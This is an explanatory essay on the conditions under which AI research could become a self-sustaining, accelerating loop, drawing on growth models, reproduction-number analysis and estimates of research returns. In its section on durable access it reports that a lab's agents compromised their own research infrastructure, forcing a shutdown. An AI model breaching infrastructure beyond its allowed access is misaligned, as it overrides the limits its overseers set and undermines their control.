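# Conditions for a self-sustaining loop of AI research progress

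## What would it mean for AI research to sustain itself?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research aims to make AI systems more capable, or cheaper to build and run. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. AI systems now write code, run experiments and find bugs at leading AI labs, and researchers use each new model to help build the next. This cycle is the AI research loop. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

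A self-sustaining loop of AI research could mean one that would keep running without human researchers, or one in which progress would keep speeding up without more researchers or chips. A loop could meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to learn more from the same amount of text, and a person or an agent (a model that can run programs and read files on its own) suggests a new rule for discarding low-quality documents. Coming up with such an idea takes almost no computing power. It draws on judgement about what is worth trying and on records of what earlier attempts found.

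The next step is to write the filter and the software to test it at scale. An agent that writes this code uses inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model. It also needs access to the existing codebase and permission to change it.

The next step is to train a few small models with the filter and a few without. This takes data and experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to various experiments and 10 percent to the final training of models.

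Evaluating whether the filter helped requires test problems with reliable answers and inference compute to run the models on them. It again requires judgement, because a small gain may be noise and a gain on small models may disappear on large ones.

If the filter survives, the laboratory includes it, along with many other changes, in the full-size run that trains the successor. That run uses training compute and all the training data, and it produces weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The successor can contribute to research only once the laboratory releases it to its own researchers. The release again requires inference compute, enough to serve everyone who wants to use the model, and a decision to let it work on the company's systems.

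OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same chain within the company and warns that a failure at any point can hold up the whole. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. People still handled the first and last steps of the loop, setting priorities, judging which results to pursue and choosing which systems to deploy.

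Anthropic tests a small version of that middle part by giving each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asking Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The test also doesn't cover the full loop, because Anthropic sets the goal beforehand and the test doesn't produce a successor model.

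### What a turn yields

A filter that works lets the laboratory reach the same capability with less training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown explained the idea to investors in a video that Willison (2026) transcribed. With a fourfold "compute multiplier", a laboratory can use 25 units of compute to train a model that used to take 100, or use the full 100 to train one that would have taken 400. Such gains compound over several years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

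A common measure of a model's capability, as distinct from its efficiency, is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single number. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The slope that Cunningham and colleagues fitted to Epoch's data implies that doubling a model's training compute adds about four and a half points. We can use the index to compare models released years apart, but because it is based on test scores, we can't tell from a one-point rise how much more research a laboratory will get done with the better model.

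### Three claims that people run together

Automatability, an autonomous loop and self-sustaining acceleration can each hold without the other two. Cunningham and colleagues define automatability as AI being able to make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, on its own and at equal cost. A loop is autonomous if it actually keeps running without human researchers, whether fast or slow. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress gets faster while outside inputs, such as human labour and compute, stay fixed.

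Research could be fully automatable without sustaining itself. If a law required a person to approve every training run, the loop would halt whenever nobody signed, even if agents matched the staff at every task. Automation would not necessarily speed up progress either. If agents did the same work as people for the same money, a laboratory with a fixed budget would progress at about the same rate as before.

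If a laboratory's staff resigned and its agents kept producing successors, each slightly better than the last, but more slowly and at greater expense than the staff had, the loop would be autonomous. It would not be accelerating, and the agents would fall short of automatability because people would have done the job better. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls this minimum "adequacy", one of many definitions that Cunningham collected in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In Cotra's terms, "parity" is the point at which removing the AIs would slow a field more than removing all the people, and "supremacy" is the point at which removing the people would raise productivity.

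Progress can accelerate without being autonomous, though this is perhaps the least intuitive case. Suppose a laboratory has 200 researchers and never hires anyone or buys a chip. The researchers choose every project and agents do the rest. If each new model doubles algorithmic efficiency, and the models arrive after twelve months, then nine, then six, progress is accelerating on fixed inputs, but it would stop if the researchers left. Anthropic describes a roughly similar future, in which people still set directions and judge results while efficiency gains compound. Real laboratories are harder to interpret because they keep adding people and chips, which could explain a faster pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

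The evidence so far on whether AI research can be automated depends heavily on the type of problem. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of a performance gap it recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

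*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study with less favourable results. Its experimenters gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses and at recognising that an approach had failed and that they should start over. A plausible explanation is that the Anthropic agents had a score to improve and these agents did not. If so, AI becomes able to do the scored part of research well before it can do the rest.

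### Good's argument and the step it omits

The idea that AI research might sustain itself goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

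Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. They support the claim that each machine can design a better one, but leave open how much better, and how long the work takes. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a largely sympathetic reconstruction of the argument, calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers shows that the thesis could fail if, for example, a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine would still be better than its designer, as Good said, but even if the series continued forever, no machine would be more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

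There is good evidence that research in other fields tends to get harder as it advances. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry added much more labour and capital as its research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

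These figures cast serious doubt on Good's "unquestionably". They don't settle the matter for AI, because a better model, unlike a better drug, does research in its own field. Each advance in AI makes the next one harder to find but also adds to the effort available for finding it. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, and Cunningham and colleagues express this as a formal condition whose terms one can try to measure. Thorstad argues that those who predict an explosion carry the burden of proof, and that Good and his successors have not met it. That seems right about Good's 1965 argument taken alone.

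Even if the feedback were strong enough for AI research to sustain itself, an intelligence explosion would require more. Cunningham and colleagues reserve that term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Acceleration is a weaker condition and can be temporary, for instance when AI speeds up one component of training until another becomes the bottleneck.

### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

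Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) and applied it to a "seed AI", a program that would understand and rewrite itself. Current usage is much looser. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, found that people who use the term agree only that it involves some feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk apply it to any such feedback. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In Anthropic's account, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use it to mean a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

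Journalists tend to use definitions between these two. Fortune (2026), for example, describes models that design and build the next generation "with little human intervention". Clark has used the term in both senses, distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which a system autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which laboratories' productivity compounds.

Because RSI is defined in different ways, two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it has begun. It has clearly begun in the weak sense, but it had not begun in Favaro and Clark's sense when they wrote in 2026. OpenAI said in September of that year that it did not yet know how to reach "full RSI" safely. Cunningham and colleagues gave up on RSI as a technical term because of this ambiguity.

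Salvaggio, a critic of the whole idea, also questions the word "self". Yudkowsky's seed AI would rewrite itself, whereas laboratories now use one model to help make another. The improvement is in the combination of models, chips, code, records and staff.

### Durable access

If the thing that improves is an entire laboratory, the loop requires more than a sufficiently clever model. Chalmers' version of the argument holds only if there are no "defeaters", which are things that stop a system from exercising its capacities, such as a disaster or active prevention. He allows that a shortage of resources might count as one. Such obstacles are routine in a working laboratory, and whether the loop can last depends largely on durable access to resources, meaning access that continues after a session ends, something fails, prices change or whoever grants it has a change of mind.

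Compute is the clearest case, since every step after the idea uses it. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service in which models trained. Training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, fell sharply. In August the company tightened the rules for its Astra model, and within a week the number of chips running Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59 percent. Most of that capacity moved to other models, but a research programme that depended on Astra would still have lost much of its compute.

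The loop also needs a continuing supply of data. Cunningham and colleagues note that better filtering of existing text looks like a one-time gain, so a loop that has already filtered its data must find or make new data. Salvaggio compares a closed loop without varied input to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker.

The need for persistent state, meaning the files, code, logs, memories and weights that remain after an agent's session ends, is easier to overlook. Research accumulates only if later workers can find and trust earlier work. If an agent tests forty filters overnight and leaves no record, the next agent may test the same forty again.

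The loop also needs discoveries to reach deployed systems, meaning the next model and the tools researchers use every day. A discovery that never enters a training run does not improve the next model. At Anthropic, finished work had to wait for human review once Claude was writing most of the code. Researchers can also be denied a new model's full abilities. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would give less effective help with building frontier language models, with no visible sign to users. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and withdrew the policy after researchers protested, as Willison recorded. Had the policy stood, an outside laboratory that ran its research on Claude could have received worse help without noticing.

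## How strong must the feedback be?

Economists would use elasticities to determine whether better models add more to research than the growing difficulty of discovery takes away. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory gets half a percent more results from one percent more researchers, with the same chips and data, the elasticity of results with respect to researchers is 0.5. When one effect feeds into another, their elasticities multiply. If one percent more training compute makes a model two percent more capable, and each percent of capability adds 0.4 percent to the laboratory's results, then one percent more training compute adds 0.8 percent to its results.

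### Research by people alone

Cunningham and colleagues begin with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. For AI, it relates the algorithmic efficiency that researchers add each year to the amount of research labour and the efficiency they already have:

new efficiency per year = (research labour)^λ × (current efficiency)^(1 − β)

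The exponent λ describes how well research divides among people. It is normally 1 or less, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly.

The exponent on current efficiency, 1 − β, determines whether progress speeds up. Suppose a laboratory with a constant staff initially improves its efficiency by 20 percent a year, and its efficiency eventually quadruples. If the exponent is 0.5, the yearly addition to efficiency has doubled, so growth has slowed to 10 percent a year. If the exponent is 1, the yearly addition has quadrupled and growth is still 20 percent. If the exponent is 1.5, the yearly addition has risen eightfold and growth has reached 40 percent.

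Cunningham and colleagues count growth as self-sustaining acceleration only when the elasticity is above 1. When it is below 1, progress continues but its percentage growth rate falls. An elasticity of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth, which economists call a knife edge because any change in the elasticity leads to one of the other two cases. In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1 when they exclude any help from AI.

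### Adding AI to the research effort

AI creates a second path from today's efficiency to tomorrow's discoveries. Better algorithms make the next model more capable, and the more capable model does more research. The strength of this path is the product of its two elasticities, and the total elasticity is that product plus the direct effect from the Jones model. Progress accelerates on fixed inputs if

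direct effect + (efficiency's effect on capability × capability's effect on research) > 1

If the direct effect is 0.4, the path through AI must add more than 0.6 for the total to exceed 1. Suppose that one percent more efficiency makes models two percent more capable. Each percent of capability must then add more than 0.3 percent to research output. If it added only 0.25 percent, the total would be 0.9, and progress would fade, though more slowly than without AI.

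The two effects multiply, so a strong one can't make up for a missing one. For example, a far more capable model would not help a laboratory whose researchers had no way to use it. The condition doesn't require full automation, because it compares rates of change. It also applies only at a given moment, so a laboratory that meets it this year may not meet it next year.

### Putting numbers in

To estimate the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI agents and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort. They assume that a given amount of effort finds the same discoveries whoever or whatever supplies it, which lets them use the record of mostly human research to predict what AI will do. The condition then becomes a product of three factors:

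return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage gain in efficiency that eventually follows from one percent more effort, after allowing for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If efficiency has grown at a constant percentage rate, the growth in effort must have just offset the growth in difficulty, and the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both grow about threefold a year, so the return is about 1.

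They measure capability in ECI points and treat each point as the same proportional gain. The slope of the index against the logarithm of training compute is about 6.5. They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency helps a model exactly as much as the same gain in compute, so they use 6.5 as the slope for both.

The remaining factor, the effect of capability on research effort, must exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent. Equivalently, the four and a half points gained by doubling efficiency must double research effort. Under this model, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, made its research 15 percent more productive.

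The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting roughly a fourfold uplift. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 ECI points apart, so a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, the three factors multiply to about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration needs. At the threshold rate, the same 16 points would have brought at least a ninefold uplift.

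### How far to trust the result

The fourfold figure is the weakest input. It comes from a survey in which employees judged their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 percent per point. People also report how much faster they finish their own tasks, but research effort includes compute, which doesn't run faster when engineers work faster. The employees were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between two other Claude models.

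These problems mostly suggest that the true figure is below 9 percent. But the threshold is also uncertain and could be below 15 percent. Estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold, depending on the study and how much of the training process it covers. If the true rate is tenfold and research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 percent a point, which a fourfold uplift would exceed.

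Research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold, however, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Laboratories don't publish what they spend on running research agents, so outsiders can't calculate how fast total effort is growing. The method also assumes steady growth, so it would become unreliable if AI began to change the pace of research.

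The slope of 6.5 is the best-measured of the three factors, but it too depends on an assumption, which is that new algorithms would help a laboratory just as much if its compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cited by Cunningham's group, found that training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new algorithms work best with a lot of compute, such a laboratory would gain less from them than the slope implies.

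The 9 percent figure is less reassuring because the effect of capability on research may be rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since the earliest models were useless for research. The 9 percent figure is an average over 16 points, so it would not show such a change. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent effect would be about twice the average, and above the threshold.

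The other reason comes from how laboratories spend their money. Cunningham and colleagues show that, for a laboratory that spends its budget efficiently, the effect of capability on research effort is the product of two numbers. The first is the percentage increase in inference compute that would be worth as much as one ECI point, and the second is the share of the research budget spent on running agents. Older studies imply that the first number is between 15 and 30 percent. At 30 percent, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running agents to reach the threshold, and at 15 percent it would have to spend all of it. An effect of 9 percent would require a share between 30 and 60 percent. Since the actual share is probably still low, this calculation suggests that 9 percent is too high for now, but that the effect will grow as laboratories move money into agents,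 as OpenAI appears to be doing quickly.

The calibration leaves out another loop, in which AI finds more efficient ways to run AI, so that a laboratory can run more agents on the same chips. This loop adds to the total feedback and could push a laboratory over the threshold when the main loop falls short. METR's evidence suggests that it is currently weak. When METR paid for agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, the improvements roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, whereas spending on human labour kept bringing gains for longer.

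The loop was probably below the threshold on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but by less than a factor of two, and several of the inputs could be wrong by that much.

### A reproduction number for research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derived nearly the same threshold from stability theory, the mathematics of whether a small disturbance grows or dies away. If a laboratory's AI gets a small, unexpected boost in research ability, it does more research, which improves the next AI, and so on. Burtsev's analysis concerns whether the boost grows or shrinks with each pass around this loop.

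The answer depends on three quantities. Recursive gain is how much an increase in AI's research capability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. Operational closure is the fraction of that potential gain that survives testing and integration and reaches the next system. Frontier hardening is the rate at which further improvement becomes less productive as capability advances. Burtsev combines them into a reproduction number:

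R = (operational closure × recursive gain) / frontier hardening

If gain is 3, hardening is 2, and half of the potential gain reaches the next system (a closure of 0.5), R is 0.75. A boost of one unit returns as 0.75 units, then 0.56, then 0.42, and eventually dies away. If the laboratory raises closure to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and the same boost returns as 1.2 units, then 1.44, then 1.73. If research then gets harder and hardening rises to 2.5 while closure stays at 0.8, R falls to 0.96 and boosts die away again, though slowly.

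The laboratory in this example crossed the threshold by wasting less of what its AI found, without a better model. With closure still at 0.5, it would have needed to raise the gain from 3 to 4.8 to get the same result. This seems to me the most useful thing that closure adds to the discussion, because closure depends in large part on ordinary management: how quickly people review code, how reliable the tests are, and whether a promising result is included in the next training run.

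Closure is different from autonomy. A laboratory can have high closure even if people check every result, provided they do it efficiently. A fully autonomous group of agents has low closure if most of its work fails evaluation or never reaches a successor. Closure can also fall as agents become more productive, if they generate work faster than the laboratory can test it. Anthropic's queue of AI-written code waiting for human review is a mild example.

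The formula doesn't include the overall pace of research. More staff and chips lead to discoveries sooner, but they also bring researchers to the harder problems sooner, and in Burtsev's basic model the two effects cancel. A laboratory that spends a lot can therefore make very fast progress even with R well below 1, so a steep rise in benchmark scores is poor evidence that the feedback has become self-amplifying.

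### Delay and the limits of a run

An improvement takes a full turn of the loop to produce better research. This delay doesn't affect whether R exceeds 1, but it limits how fast a boost can grow. However much research a laboratory does, the boost can't multiply by more than R in each delay period. With R at 1.2 and Burtsev's reference delay of six months, a boost needs at least 1.9 years to double. If the laboratory cuts the delay to three months, the minimum is still just under a year, so it could cross the threshold and notice nothing unusual for some time.

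The delay matters even more for an intelligence explosion, where capability has to reach infinity in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this can't happen unless the time for one turn of the loop shrinks towards zero. If each turn takes at least a day, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. In an older model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, they make the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, so the model goes through infinitely many doublings by then.

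Ord thinks real turns of the loop are highly unlikely to become arbitrarily short. If they level off at, say, a week, progress can still be faster than exponential for as long as the improvements last, so one can reject a literal singularity and still expect very rapid acceleration. The usual equations leave out this possibility because they assume instantaneous feedback, and in their standard form any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a definite date.

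Hardening limits how long the acceleration can last. Burtsev supposes that any research paradigm, meaning a basic approach such as today's language models, has an effective limit, and that research gets harder as capability nears it. In his reference case, hardening starts at 2 and reaches 2.5 a fifth of the way to the limit, 4 at the halfway point and 20 at nine tenths. Since the gain stays finite, R must eventually drop below 1. He calls the distance left the recursive runway. A new architecture or a scientific breakthrough can extend it, so a laboratory might have several bursts of acceleration separated by slower periods.

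Burtsev simulated this for different values of the gain, with closure starting at 0.5 and rising as AI improves. He put artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the limit and artificial superintelligence (ASI) four fifths of the way.

| Recursive gain | Highest R reached | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
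| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match surveys of AI researchers and picked the gains to show different kinds of behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts. The comparisons between rows are more informative. With a gain of 0.5, the feedback never comes close to amplifying itself, yet it brings ASI forward by 22 years. With a gain of 3, R is only briefly and slightly above 1, but the progress made during that period isn't lost when it ends. Stronger feedback shortens the interval between AGI and ASI much more than the wait for AGI.

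### Several laboratories at once

Laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's models, so some of one laboratory's gains help the others. Suppose that each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories produces 0.8 units there in the next round (an R of 0.8) and 0.3 units at the other. Each laboratory's gains would shrink every round if it worked alone, but together each unit produces 1.1 units in the next round, so the gains grow.

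Burtsev proves this for any number of laboratories, showing that each can be below 1 while the group is above 1. In one of his simulations, three laboratories that shared freely went from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, while laboratories that kept most of their findings to themselves took 6.1 years, despite putting in more effort. As before, the parameters are illustrative. But if the effect is real, a measurement at a single laboratory could miss a loop that runs through several.

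### Estimates of the returns to software research

The return to research, usually written *r* in the literature, is the number of times that output doubles when total research input doubles. In the Jones model, it equals λ divided by β. Suppose AI did all of the research, and doubling software efficiency doubled the number of AI researchers a laboratory could run on its chips. Doubling efficiency would then double research effort, and progress would accelerate if *r* were above 1.

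Most published estimates of *r* are for this fully automated case, so they can be above 1 without contradicting the finding that today's loop is too weak. An *r* of 1.2 means that progress would accelerate once AI had taken over the research. The 9 percent figure is for laboratories where people still do much of the research.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) collects values of *r* from several kinds of software, including about 1.4 for training image classifiers, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard optimisation method. These figures cover only gains in efficiency. After adjusting upward for gains in capability and downward for limited experimental compute, Davidson and Houlden (2025) arrived at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson (2025) considered 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range for the present. Forethought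 puts the chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 percent, assuming nobody acts to slow them down. It also expects *r* to fall below 1 eventually, as software nears its limits.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain why the ranges are so wide in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. One common method measures research input by the number of published papers. It gives central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but it misses ideas that cross from one field to another. For example, language models depend on residual connections, a technique that owes much to work in computer vision.

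They also tried a more direct method, based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field roughly tripled each year. With two thirds of spending on compute, this gives an *r* just under 1. But automation would multiply only the labour, and if experimental compute stayed fixed, two thirds of the input would not grow. Under a simple assumption about how labour and compute combine, this cuts every estimate of *r* to a third, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates then fell below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also notes that *r* is lower for labour alone than for labour, data and compute together.

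Whether such a large cut is right depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this at four leading laboratories in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but their two models gave divergent results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two further errors, which have opposite effects. Some analyses used figures for software progress that were too low, and correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. But they also ignored innovations that help mainly at large scale, which make progress more dependent on compute.

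*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis from one kind of research to a network, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads across tasks quickly enough, but that is far from certain. The simulation also assumes full automation of software research from the start, so it is little help in predicting when or whether a laboratory will achieve it.

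Even a precise estimate of *r* from past data might not settle the matter. The Jones model implies that with enough researchers, progress at any moment can be as fast as you like. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to build and test some changes before they could start on others. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work can allow faster progress, but finding those tools also takes research.

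If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than the technology in general, an explosion takes longer. If it rises more slowly than that, automation may bring faster growth that never accelerates. In Trammell's model, an *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one. People have always been scarce enough that the ceiling rarely mattered, so we can learn little about it from historical data.

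### Comparing the models

The two thresholds are the same inequality if we measure capability in Burtsev's model by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and ignore the delay. His closure times gain is then the strength of the path through AI, and his hardening is 1 minus the direct effect in the Jones model, so R exceeds 1 exactly when the total elasticity does. On this reading, the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives an R of about 0.56. I treat that as closer to an upper bound than a central estimate, because the staff who reported a fourfold uplift were judging how much more they produced, and some of that output may not have gone into the next model.

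In both models, therefore, automation, high capability and fast progress are each insufficient for self-sustaining acceleration. Such acceleration can also begin before AI research is fully automated and end before AI reaches any ultimate limit. The models differ mostly in what they show. Cunningham and colleagues connect the condition to data that laboratories could publish, while Burtsev separates an AI's potential contribution from the part that is realized, and shows the effect of the delay.

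Neither shows how much a more capable AI would help research. Burtsev had no direct measurements of gain, closure or hardening, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on how capability affects research effort. Both also reduce capability to a single number, which leaves out the possibility that AI gets better at tuning algorithms, where results are easy to check, without getting much better at anything else. Most of the estimates of *r* have a related problem, because they treat progress as the ability to run more copies of the same AI. Ord calls what they describe an efficiency explosion, and Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little.

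The equations also assume durable access. When OpenAI shut down its training service in July 2026, its agents were as capable as before, but much less of their work could reach a successor. In Burtsev's terms, closure fell, which lowered R. A laboratory that loses access often enough could stay below the threshold however good its models are.

A laboratory could measure some of the missing numbers. It could give the newer of two models to a random half of its research teams and the older one to the rest, then compare how much each group gets done. Cunningham and colleagues ask for roughly this kind of trial. If the models were one ECI point apart, the difference to look for would be 15 percent.

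## Can the loop get enough compute?

A trial like that would measure how much a better model helps a laboratory with its current mix of researchers and chips. That benefit could change as agents take over more of the work, because research needs experiments as well as the thinking that agents supply.

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a week, then gains agents that do the work of ninety more researchers. If every idea needs one experiment and nobody can tell beforehand which ideas will work, the agents add nothing, because the laboratory can still test only ten ideas a week. But it may learn several times as much from the same chips if the agents can pick more promising experiments, make them smaller, or catch bugs that would have spoiled them.

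### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as with gas and electricity for heating a house. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as with pilots and aeroplanes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions.

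The usual formula for combining labour and compute is

research effort = [½ × compute^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where the halves give the two inputs equal weight. If a laboratory starts with one unit of each and never gets more compute, adding labour has these effects:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |
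| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 |

At a σ of 0.5, research effort never quite doubles, however many agents the laboratory adds. At 1 or above it has no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu calculated how this changes the threshold for explosive growth once AI can do everything that a human researcher does. Suppose that the direct effect of current efficiency on new discoveries is 0.4, as in the earlier examples, and that one percent more research effort adds 0.8 percent to discoveries. If labour and compute are substitutes, the two numbers add up to 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, so progress accelerates on fixed chips. At a σ of exactly 1, only labour's share of the 0.8 counts, so if labour has a third of the weight, the total is 0.67. If labour and compute are complements, the 0.8 drops out and the direct effect alone would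 have to exceed 1. If it did, a constant human staff could accelerate progress without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Progress could still speed up temporarily if labour and compute are complements, until the laboratory ran short of experiments.

### Evidence from four laboratories

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. The more easily a laboratory can replace people with chips, the more it will shift towards chips when wages rise relative to the price of computation. They collected headcounts, wages and chip rental prices, which gave them 27 yearly observations.

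They tried two versions of the model. One treats all computing operations as equally useful for research. Computation became much cheaper over the decade while wages did not fall, and the laboratories greatly increased their compute per employee. This version gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. With equal weights on labour and compute, ten times the labour with the same chips would yield 4.6 times the research effort.

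The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest models. If the price of computation halves but the newest model uses ten times as much, a full-size experiment costs five times as much as before. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, yet the laboratories spent a growing share of their money on them, as one would expect if staff couldn't replace experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which labour and experiments are perfect complements.

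It isn't clear which version to believe. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, σ should have stayed about the same when Whitfill and Wu added the size of the newest models to the calculation. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. The two versions still disagreed when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024, started in 2020 or used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. A different way of pricing compute lowered the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

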